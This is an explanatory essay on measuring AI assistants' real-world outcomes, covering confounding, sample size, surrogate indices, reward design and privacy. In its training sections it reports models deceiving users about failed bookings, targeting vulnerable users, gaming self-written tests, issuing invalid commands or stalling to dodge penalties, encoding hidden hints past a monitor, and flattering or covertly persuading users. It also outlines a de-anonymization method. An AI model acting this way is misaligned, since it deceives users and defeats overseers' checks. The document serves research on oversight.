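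According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of this problem, not only those that define probability as a frequency. He separated the metaphysical question of whether one correct probability exists for the case from the epistemological question of how anybody could know which class to use. He thought we could at best solve the metaphysical one. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* replies that there is no real problem, since a prediction always depends on how someone has described the case. An overseer who accepts this must still decide which description to use.

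### What an analyst can do about it

When two models disagree about many people, data can often show which is wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) gives a procedure. The analyst finds the people on whom the models differ widely, checks how those people fared on average, corrects the model that was further off, and repeats until few large disagreements remain. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) applies the idea to estimates of benefit. The two models then mostly agree, though both may still leave out the trait that matters.

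Another remedy is partial pooling, which avoids an all-or-nothing choice between a narrow group and a broad one:

pooled estimate = w × narrow estimate + (1 − w) × broad estimate

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is how much the true benefit varies between narrow groups, and SE is the standard error of the narrow estimate. Suppose the 50 closest people on each side suggest a benefit of 0.7 hours, with a standard error of 0.2, and the average for all users is 0.1. If τ is 0.1, then w is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is 0.22 hours. The narrow estimate gets more weight as its standard error falls, so with 800 people on each side, w would be 0.8 and the pooled estimate 0.58 hours.

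Causal forests use the data to select which traits to match on. The analyst grows many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits users on whichever trait best separates those who benefit more from those who benefit less. One part of the data is used to choose the splits and another to estimate the benefit in each group, so that chance patterns in the first part don't bias the estimates. People who often land in the same group as the woman count as her neighbours. In the 2015 paper that compared random forests with nearest-neighbour matching, forests did substantially better, especially when many recorded traits were irrelevant.

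Finding such differences takes a lot of data. If the analyst splits each group of 800 in half, the difference between the halves' benefits has a standard error of 0.10 hours, twice that of the average benefit. Halving that error would take 3,200 people in each group. The analyst should also test the result on new users by ranking them by predicted benefit, randomly giving some the help, and checking whether it benefits those ranked highest more than those ranked lowest.

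People who judge transcripts face the same problem, even though they read one case at a time. A sleep doctor who expects the woman's advice to work is probably thinking of patients who lay awake worrying and got better. Those patients are a reference class too, but the doctor hasn't stated who is in it, may remember the successes best, and may have met only people troubled enough to visit a clinic. The doctor may also know how a particular detail changes the outcome, as with Meehl's broken leg, and then needs no record of similar cases. Otherwise, asking the doctor which patients the prediction relies on would let an analyst check how people like them fared.

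## Separating the effect of the help from everything else

An analyst can match users carefully and still misjudge the benefit, because people who ask for help may differ from people who don't. This is an example of confounding, in which something other than the help affects both who gets it and how they fare.

Suppose sleep advice adds 0.3 hours for everybody. Without it, users with severe insomnia would sleep 5 hours and users with mild insomnia would sleep 7. Among people who ask an assistant for advice, 80% have severe insomnia, compared with 20% of people who don't ask. Their hours of sleep two months later are:

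| | Severe insomnia | Mild insomnia | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for advice | 5.3 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Did not ask | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.6 |

The people who got advice sleep 0.9 hours less on average, so helpful advice looks harmful. The gap has two parts:

observed difference = benefit + difference without any help

−0.9 = 0.3 + (5.4 − 6.6)

In this example, the people who asked would have averaged 5.4 hours without the advice. Confounding can also make useless advice look good. If the people who ask are the most determined to sleep better, they may improve more than others whatever the assistant tells them. A larger sample corrects neither problem, and it makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

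### Remedies, from strongest to weakest

**Random assignment** prevents confounding. If a company decides by lot who gets the help, severity, motivation and unrecorded traits are equally likely to end up in either group. The analyst still has to assume that the help doesn't spread from one group to the other, and that people whose outcomes are missing are alike in both groups. At Penda, clinicians with and without the AI tool worked in the same clinics and could swap ideas, which Agweyu and colleagues say would tend to shrink any difference between the groups. A configuration error also gave some clinicians in the comparison group temporary access to the tool.

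Companies can usually assign only the offer of help, since users are free to ignore it. To estimate the effect on those who take it up, the analyst divides:

effect on people who take up the help = effect of the offer / difference in take-up

If an offer of advice adds 0.1 hours on average and raises the share of people who get advice by 50 percentage points, the advice adds 0.2 hours for the people who got it because of the offer. This assumes the offer has no effect on people whose use of advice it doesn't change.

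**Staggered release** is the next best option when a company wants everyone to have a new version eventually. It releases the version to some regions before others and compares them in the meantime. If the company doesn't choose the order at random, the analyst should compare changes rather than levels:

estimated benefit = change in early regions − change in late regions

Suppose one region gets the new version in March and another in June. Between February and May, average sleep rises from 6.2 to 6.5 hours in the first region and from 6.4 to 6.5 in the second. The estimated benefit is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 hours. The analyst has to assume that sleep would have changed equally in both regions without the release, and a heatwave in only one of them would break that assumption.

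The comparison ends when the late regions get the new version, unless the company holds some users back for longer. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, calls long-running holdback groups the gold standard for measuring long-term effects. But companies often keep updating everyone else's version, so the comparison measures the combined effect of a series of changes.

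**Matching on prior outcomes** is possible even when everyone already has access. The analyst compares users who asked for advice with users who didn't ask but had been sleeping equally badly. In the example above, comparing severe cases with severe cases and mild with mild gives the correct answer of 0.3 hours. The analyst should match on several months of sleep, because someone who normally sleeps seven hours will probably recover from one bad week, while someone who has slept five hours for years probably won't.

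Matching assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both whether people ask for help and how they sleep later. This assumption fails for the woman with the new job if the analyst doesn't know about the job. The job prompted her to ask, and she would have slept better anyway once she got used to it.

Researchers tested such methods at the music service Pandora, which had randomly varied how many adverts people heard over 21 months. They tried to estimate the long-term effects without using the random assignment. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with detailed controls.

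**Sensitivity analysis** doesn't remove confounding. It tells the analyst how much confounding it would take to explain the result. In the simplest case:

false benefit = effect of the unrecorded trait × difference in how common it is

Suppose the matched comparison shows a benefit of 0.3 hours of sleep, and people whose insomnia has a temporary cause gain an extra hour when the cause passes. To account for the whole benefit, temporary causes would have to be 30 percentage points more common among people who asked for help than among those who didn't. The analyst then has to judge whether a gap that large is plausible, and the conclusion is no more reliable than that judgment.

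The same approach works for missing outcomes. Penda's researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. If treatment had failed for 10% of them, about five times the usual rate, the failure rates would have risen only from 2.2% to 2.3% with AI and from 2.0% to 2.1% without it.

### Raw and adjusted results at Penda

Random assignment balances groups on average, but a single trial can still be unbalanced if it assigns few units. The Penda trial analysed 9,347 patients but assigned only 103 clinicians, and each clinician's patients went into the same group. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose clinician had the tool (2.2%) and for 94 of the other 4,654 (2.0%). But after Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, though not by enough to rule out chance.

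The two groups drew their patients from different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. Clinics also differ in case mix, meaning how ill their patients are and with what. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
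|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 40 of 3,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

At each clinic, the failure rate is a quarter lower with AI, but the overall rate is higher with AI because most of the AI group's patients went to the clinic where treatment fails more often.

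Something like this probably happened at Penda. The two groups had similar ages and diagnoses, and the result changed direction when the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician. Also adjusting for patients' traits and clinicians' experience changed the odds ratio only from 0.77 to 0.72. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but they came from a model that pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so they are weaker evidence than 14 separate results would be.

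Clustering also makes chance differences larger. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so 90 of them provide less information than 90 unrelated patients. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the required sample by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients of the same clinician. The Penda researchers planned for a design effect of 1.5. With 90 patients per clinician, a correlation of just 0.006 would produce it, and 9,347 patients would then be worth only about 6,200 unrelated ones. The raw gap between the groups came to about seven patients, so a few clinicians with difficult caseloads could have caused it.

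The adjusted figure is the better guide here, but an analyst who tries several adjustments can pick the one that makes the product look best. An overseer should insist that the adjustment be chosen before anyone sees the outcomes. An AI company can avoid much of the problem by assigning users individually.

### How many people a comparison needs

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, offered a rule of thumb that researchers can memorise:

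n per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, it needs

16 × 0.0175 × 0.9825 / 0.005² ≈ 11,000 people per group

Rarer outcomes and smaller differences require more people:

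| Fall to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Treatment failures, 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,400 |
| Treatment failures, 2.0% to 1.5% | 11,000 |
| Serious events, 0.36% to 0.27% | 62,000 |

Serious events are deaths and hospital admissions, which occurred at a rate of roughly 0.36% without the tool. The last row totals 124,000 people, in line with the Penda researchers' estimate of more than 100,000. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, puts the number at about 139,000 and calls treatment failures "just too rare in primary care". The table's figures are for people assigned individually. With a design effect of 1.5, the 11,000 would become 16,500.

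For outcomes such as hours of sleep, the rule is

n per group ≈ 16 × σ² / d²

With a standard deviation of one hour, about 180 people per group are enough to detect a benefit of 0.3 hours, and 1,600 are enough for 0.1 hours. Recording how people slept before the trial reduces these numbers, because the analyst can adjust for existing differences. If earlier and later sleep correlate at r, the trial needs only (1 − r²) times as many people, or about half as many when r is 0.7.

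A harm that nobody has seen yet has no observed rate to put into the formula. For such cases, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three, which follows from the earlier calculation about rare disasters. If none of n patients has come to harm, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n. Reviewers at Penda attributed no serious event to the AI tool among 4,693 patients, so the risk could be up to about 1 in 1,560. Over Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be 256 people harmed. The true number may well be zero, but ruling out a risk above 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 patients without a case. The rule also assumes that reviewers would recognise the harm if it occurred.

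### Effects too small to see in one person

A large online service could run a trial with 22,000 people, which few clinics could do. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. If a million people a year ask an assistant about sleep, the trial would need about 2% of them.

Comparing large groups is also the only way to measure effects too small to notice in one person. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured one such effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own assistant, had registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions. For eight weeks, one version covertly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone,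 whenever it came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The covert version moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21. The interval around the covert estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so even this trial was too small to establish an effect on that question. A more sensitive score combining three questions shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, which was only just distinguishable from zero. Someone reading the conversations could not have measured effects this small, because if the assistant changed one mind in a hundred, the reader wouldn't know whose. A reader who had seen only the openly persuasive conversations might have expected a much larger effect.

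But the transcripts helped explain why the effect was so small. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues used the division described above to estimate the effect on people who received a covert argument because of their assignment. It was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the 0.36 from one open conversation. They also point out that auditors could catch a company using covert arguments by checking whether its assistant has started giving more political replies to the same prompts. Auditors could do that before anyone measured a change in opinion.

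### Results that arrive late

By the time researchers publish a trial, the model they tested may be out of date. The Penda trial tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024. The trial enrolled patients from April to July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a "temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down in early 2025 became outdated even sooner, since its next experiment, begun that August, suggested that AI sped them up.

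Much of this delay is avoidable. Penda's patients needed only 14 days of follow-up, and most of the remaining time was spent on analysis, writing and review. Velez and colleagues finished their last survey on 1 October 2026 and released their results on 25 November. A company that analyses its own data could be faster, but it would still have to wait for slow outcomes, such as whether someone is still in a new job after a year.

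Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, offer a way to estimate such late effects early. Applied to sleep advice, it works like this:

1. **Learn from past users.** In older data, find how sleep after a year depends on early results, such as sleep and bedtime habits after two weeks.
2. **Predict for new users.** Run a randomised comparison of two versions of the assistant, record the same early results, and use them to predict each person's sleep after a year. This prediction is the surrogate index.
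3. **Subtract.** The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the two groups' average predictions.

Suppose that in the older data, each extra hour of sleep after two weeks goes with 0.5 hours more after a year, and keeping to a fixed wake time goes with another 0.2 hours. If a new version adds 0.2 hours of sleep after two weeks and gets 10% more people to keep a fixed wake time, the predicted effect after a year is

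(0.5 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.10) = 0.12 hours

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had followed people for nine years. They hid Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from its early results, using data from three other places to learn how early and late employment were related. The estimated effects on the employment rate were:

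| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Actual effect, averaged over nine years | 6.4 |
| Effect in the first six quarters, taken at face value | 11.7 |
| Surrogate index from the first six quarters | 6.1 |
| Surrogate index from the first quarter only | 1.1 |

The programme's effect faded over time, so taking the early results at face value overstated it nearly twofold. The index from six quarters was almost exactly right, but the index from one quarter missed most of the effect. The researchers knew that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results to compare with.

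### When early results mislead

The surrogate index depends on three assumptions. First, the comparison between versions must be free of confounding, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early results must account for the whole long-term effect, the same condition Prentice set for a valid proxy. Third, the relationship between early and late results must be the same for past and new users. In the job-training test, the third assumption did not strictly hold, but the index still came close. Athey and colleagues calculate that without the second assumption, six quarters of data would have been compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 percentage points to a gain of 12.4.

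A new version of the assistant could easily break the second assumption. If it started recommending sleeping tablets that stop working after a month, people would sleep well at two weeks, and an index built from past users who changed their habits would wrongly predict a lasting gain.

Hidden differences between past users can also distort the index, even if the new comparison is randomised. People with quiet lives tend to sleep well both after two weeks and after a year, so the older data may exaggerate how much an early gain contributes to a later one. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), this confounding leads to overestimates. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change that improves the early measure makes the later outcome worse. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified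 method for cases where hidden differences are likely.

Experts at the platforms consider outright reversals rare. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months 95% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because most such experiments show no clear effect at either point. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that when the index, calculated from the two-week data, supported launching a change, the two-month results agreed 79% of the time, but the index missed 35% of the changes that the two-month results supported.

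The reversals that do occur often involve the quality of content. Facebook removed several quality checks, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Making an assistant more flattering seems closer to allowing clickbait than to redesigning a button, so overseers should be especially wary of good early results for such a change. These studies measured activity on a platform, which may not track how well people are doing.

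Companies can also spoil an early measure by optimizing for it. One workshop participant described a platform that finds a link between being active on day 7 and being active on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. More people would be active on day 7, but that might no longer predict whether they are active on day 60. A sleep assistant that reminded users to go to bed early just before the two-week survey would have the same problem.

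The workshop participants broadly agreed that a company must run at least some experiments for the full period to validate an index, but that it can learn a great deal from even a few. An AI company could keep a small random group of users on an older version for a year, use data from the first two weeks to predict how their sleep will differ from other users', and then check the prediction.

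## What happens when a model is trained on outcomes

A company that surveys users about their sleep two months after they use its assistant could treat the answers as a reward, training the assistant to write more of the replies that precede good sleep. A measure is much more likely to become unreliable when it is used for training than when it is used only for monitoring. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a poorer guide once people have a reason to raise it. The law also applies to users' ratings, and the case for training on outcomes starts with the problems caused by training on ratings.

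### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues found that simulated shoppers grew more satisfied as their purchases got worse. They explain this result by distinguishing two ways to value advice. The *foresight value* is how well users expect things to turn out, based on what they believe after the conversation. The *hindsight value* is how well things should turn out according to a model of the world that does not depend on what the chatbot told them. A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by changing the user's beliefs.

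Take the earlier customer who needs an 8K screen when none is on offer, and suppose that a suitable screen is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing and both values are 0. If it claims that one of the screens is 8K, and she is 90% sure this is true, then

foresight value = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −1) = 0.8

hindsight value = −1

The lie earns a good rating on the spot but a bad one after delivery. Similarly, an assistant could earn a thumbs-up from the woman with the new job by promising that she will sleep well within a week.

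Liang and colleagues wanted ratings made with hindsight, but without waiting for real outcomes or exposing anyone to bad advice. They had a language model simulate what the customer did next and what resulted, then collected a simulated rating. They tried this in the online shop and in two other settings, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In all three, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered utility (the outcome score described earlier), while training on hindsight ratings raised utility. In the shop, training on hindsight ratings also raised satisfaction.

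They then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the item:

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
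| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that saw only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot.

Hindsight was easy in this task because a screen either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and participants found out within minutes. The outcomes used in training were also simulated one customer at a time, not taken from records of similar customers. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can work despite errors because the chatbot can't influence those errors. That removes an incentive to deceive, but it doesn't show which advice works. A model that simulates the woman's sleep two months from now can use only its existing assumptions about sleep, so its forecast is closer to a transcript judgment than to a downstream outcome.

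### Learning from many people at once

Real outcomes would supply the missing knowledge, but they are very noisy. Suppose one reply adds 0.1 hours more sleep than another, and sleep varies between users with a standard deviation of one hour. If we pick a random user from each group, the user who got the better reply will sleep longer only about 53% of the time.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. They accept that feedback becomes sparser and noisier the longer it is delayed, and that training then drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. They would use follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only after validating them. They also suggest signals that are easier to collect, such as a model that predicts from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out. An overseer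 would have to check such a predictor like any other proxy measure.

Averaging over many people reduces the noise. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used past adverts that differed only in their wording, each seen by thousands of people, to train a model to predict which wording drew more clicks. Meta then trained a second model, AdLlama, to write text that the first scored highly. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, those who had AdLlama got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those whose model only imitated good adverts.

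This is the clearest success for training on the responses of many people, and it is measured in clicks, which Meta trained the model to increase. Jiang and colleagues say they used clicks in place of purchases, which were too rare to train on. They also had to penalise length, because the model tended to write too much.

A delayed measure can be a poor choice too. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes how recommender systems moved from pursuing clicks to "long-term value", which in practice usually meant keeping people on the platform. Retention can rise with addiction as well as with satisfaction. Measuring retention would also have rated the Mexican mental health app poorly, because most women stopped using it even though its benefits lasted. The paper adds that long-term effects are hard to trace to particular model behaviours, and that the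 evidence usually arrives too late to influence training.

### What models learned from users' reactions

Researchers first studied the dangers with simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, some users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

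Following up with users after their trips would have exposed the false bookings. But the targeting could go undetected if only average outcomes were measured. If an assistant causes 2% of users to lose an hour of sleep and the rest to gain 0.05 hours, average sleep still rises by about 0.03 hours.

A third setting shows the danger of measuring outcomes too early. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic. Because their users were simulated, they could show that training can produce such behavior, but not how often it does in practice.

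Meta has since tried something similar with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used as feedback the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot, partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. They trained a model to predict hearts and tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts. The model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave hearts.

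They then made predicted hearts part of the reward, alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on at least a million prompts per version:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The trained chatbots became more cheerful, said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. A sleep assistant that also asked fewer follow-up questions might never ask about the user's evenings.

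The correlation of 0.95 was real, but it was measured on chatbots that were not rewarded for saying goodbye early. A sleep survey could fail in the same way. Suppose good advice adds 0.3 hours to both real and reported sleep, while telling users they are "sleeping better already" adds 0.6 hours to reported sleep and nothing to real sleep. If no existing assistant says this, the survey tracks real sleep well. Once a company trains an assistant on the survey, the reassurance earns twice as much reward as the advice. An overseer therefore has to validate a proxy again on models trained to raise it.

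After OpenAI added thumbs-up data to its training, flattery of this kind also appeared in a GPT-4o update, which the company withdrew. But such problems don't always make a product fail. GitHub tuned Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, to maximise the number of suggestions accepted. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code, which is closer to an outcome. Its newer model raised that figure by 20% and acceptance by 12%, although an early version padded its code with comments until GitHub penalised them.

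### Avoiding the hard cases

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes what may be the fastest training loop of this kind, in which Composer, the coding tool Cursor's model, was retrained on users' behaviour as often as every five hours. In a randomised comparison, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

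Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

Hospitals have responded to outcome measures in a similar way. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish report cards showing death rates after heart bypass surgery for individual hospitals or surgeons. The figures allowed for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can see risks that such adjustments miss. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) used national Medicare data and found that the report cards helped to match patients with suitable hospitals but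 also led providers to select their patients. According to a University of Bristol summary, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and instead gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Overall, care used more resources and patients fared worse, especially the sicker ones, and the paper concludes that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

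A hospital's published death rate for surgery can fall while more people die. Imagine a hospital that operates on 900 routine patients, of whom 1% die, and 100 severely ill patients, of whom 10% die. That makes 19 deaths, a rate of 1.9%. If the hospital stops operating on the severely ill, its published rate falls to 1.0%. But if 15% of them die without surgery, total deaths rise from 19 to 24.

An assistant rewarded for its users' sleep could gain in the same way by sending everyone with severe insomnia to a doctor after their first message. That would be the right advice for some of them, which makes this kind of selection hard to spot. Cursor makes the related point about an earlier model, Tab, that a high acceptance rate depends partly on withholding suggestions at the right times. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a model is using good judgment or avoiding difficult cases.

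The company can remove much of the incentive by randomly assigning users to versions before their first message and rewarding each version for the average outcome of everyone assigned to it, including people the assistant turned away. Cursor's first repair followed the same principle by counting broken commands as failures. But this method produces only one number per version, and training needs a score for every reply. To score replies, the company could compare each user's sleep with the average for similar users. This stops the assistant from gaining by favouring young or healthy people only if the company has recorded age and health. Like the surgeons, the assistant may also know of risks that the adjustment leaves out, because it can learn of them from the conversation.

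### Rewarding approved steps

Developers can instead use process-based supervision, which rewards how a model works, whatever the result. A grader might mark each line of a mathematical solution, or check whether a sleep assistant asked about medication. This uses transcript judgments as the reward.

Grading the steps is not always enough. Reinforcement learning usually adds up the scores from all the steps, so a model can profit from an early step that makes later scores easier to earn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a remedy they call myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training chooses each step to maximise

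reward now + all expected later rewards

Their method replaces the second term:

reward now + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The optimisation is short-sighted because the model's reward doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. Any planning has to consist of steps whose value the overseer can see.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and was scored on its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy. Its score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of tests. The new method prevented this cheating without requiring the researchers to detect it. The model's training score was lower, but its programs were better.

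In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The new method prevented this, but the hints returned when the researchers based approval of each summary on its outcome, the decision that a fixed copy of the model went on to make.

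Farquhar and colleagues therefore object to the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues recommend. If a grader sees the result before scoring a step, training can again reward the model for reaching that result by hidden means. But Farquhar and colleagues concede that their own method can't prevent flattery, which can win approval in a single reply, whereas hindsight feedback addresses a different fault by making empty promises less rewarding. An overseer who used approval to train a sleep assistant would need graders who aren't easily swayed by flattery, and so couldn't rely on the users the assistant advises.

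Training on approval also loses benefits that the overseer can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts and later proved brilliant. Training on those experts' approval would probably have discouraged it. The same could happen with advice, since the specialists who forecast the effect of the Mexican app expected less than half its actual benefit.

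In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend their method for existing systems and advised closer monitoring first. They also warned against using a weak monitor as part of the reward, comparing it to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Williams and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of their trips.

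### Keeping an outcome out of training

A company could train on approval and use sleep only as a check. The experiments give some reason to think this would work. The separate tests exposed the bad programs, and the utility score exposed the dishonest shopping chatbot, because neither measure had been part of the reward.

Keeping a check out of the reward is not enough. The check also has to measure the outcome that matters among the people the assistant serves. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language on their manipulative models, and the scores often barely changed. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm. The tests used general questions, but the harm occurred with particular users.

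A measure can also influence the assistant without entering the reward. If a company tests ten versions and launches the one whose users sleep best, it is selecting on sleep. When each estimate has a standard error of 0.05 hours and the versions are equally good, the winner will look about 0.08 hours better than it is. Retesting the winner on new users corrects that error, but it won't show whether the version won by making people *report* more sleep, since the new users will report more too. To detect this, the company needs a different measure, such as a wristband that records sleep.

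Choosing among ten versions still exerts much less pressure than training. Han and colleagues ran about 10,000 training steps of 128 examples each, a total of 1.28 million examples across all their rewards. A measure that guides a few launches a year should therefore stay useful much longer than one used as a reward. Nobody seems to have measured how much longer, and it probably depends on how easily an assistant can raise the figure without helping. For example, hours recorded by a wristband are harder to influence than hours remembered in a survey.

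A company also has to repeat the check as its assistant changes. At Cursor's fastest pace, it could replace its model 288 times in the 60 days needed to learn how one version's users slept. It could keep a random group of users on each major version for the full period and compare their survey answers with wristband data. If reported sleep rises by 0.3 hours and recorded sleep by only 0.1, the survey has started to overstate the improvement, even if nobody trained the model on it.

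Keeping an outcome out of training also has a drawback. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) argues that surgeons have less reason to select patients when report cards stay private, but it also cites research in which the quality of care improved only when the results were public. An AI company that keeps sleep data out of training has to use them another way, such as by having people read the transcripts of users who slept badly and revise what the graders approve. This is slower than training on the data directly, but it gives someone a chance to reject a change that improves the sleep figures by the wrong means.

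## Privacy and fairness to the individual

To read the transcripts of users who slept badly, a company first has to find out how its users sleep. For the woman with the new job, it would need her age, occupation and past sleep to find people like her. It would also need a record of the advice she got and later data on her sleep and employment. To link these records, it would have to keep her account number or email address with them for a year. People who got no advice would have to supply the same data, although they never asked for help. With 800 people in each group, the company would hold 1,600 people's health records to evaluate one kind of advice for one kind of user.

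Transcript review can involve far fewer people. A reader can learn a lot from 200 chats without knowing who wrote them, and the company can delete the chats afterward. But the reader sees users' own words, which may reveal things about a marriage or an employer that have nothing to do with sleep. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) adds that reviewing conversations is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material. By contrast, the study of the Mexican mental health app collected months of data on women's health and work but none of their conversations.

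### How anonymous data can identify people

Removing names does little to protect a detailed record. In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed how someone who knew a little about a subscriber's viewing could find that person's record. The attacker gives each record points for ratings and dates that roughly match what they know, with more points for films that few people have rated. If the best record scores far above the second best, the attacker accepts it as the right one.

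Narayanan and Shmatikov used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database to identify the Netflix records of known users and uncover their apparent political preferences. Eight ratings were enough to identify 99% of records, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

The attack works because detailed records differ so much that most subscribers had no close match anywhere in the data. These differences also make it hard to find comparable users. In the earlier example of an assistant with a million users, only about one user would match a given person on twenty yes/no traits, so a list of those traits would identify someone almost as well as a name.

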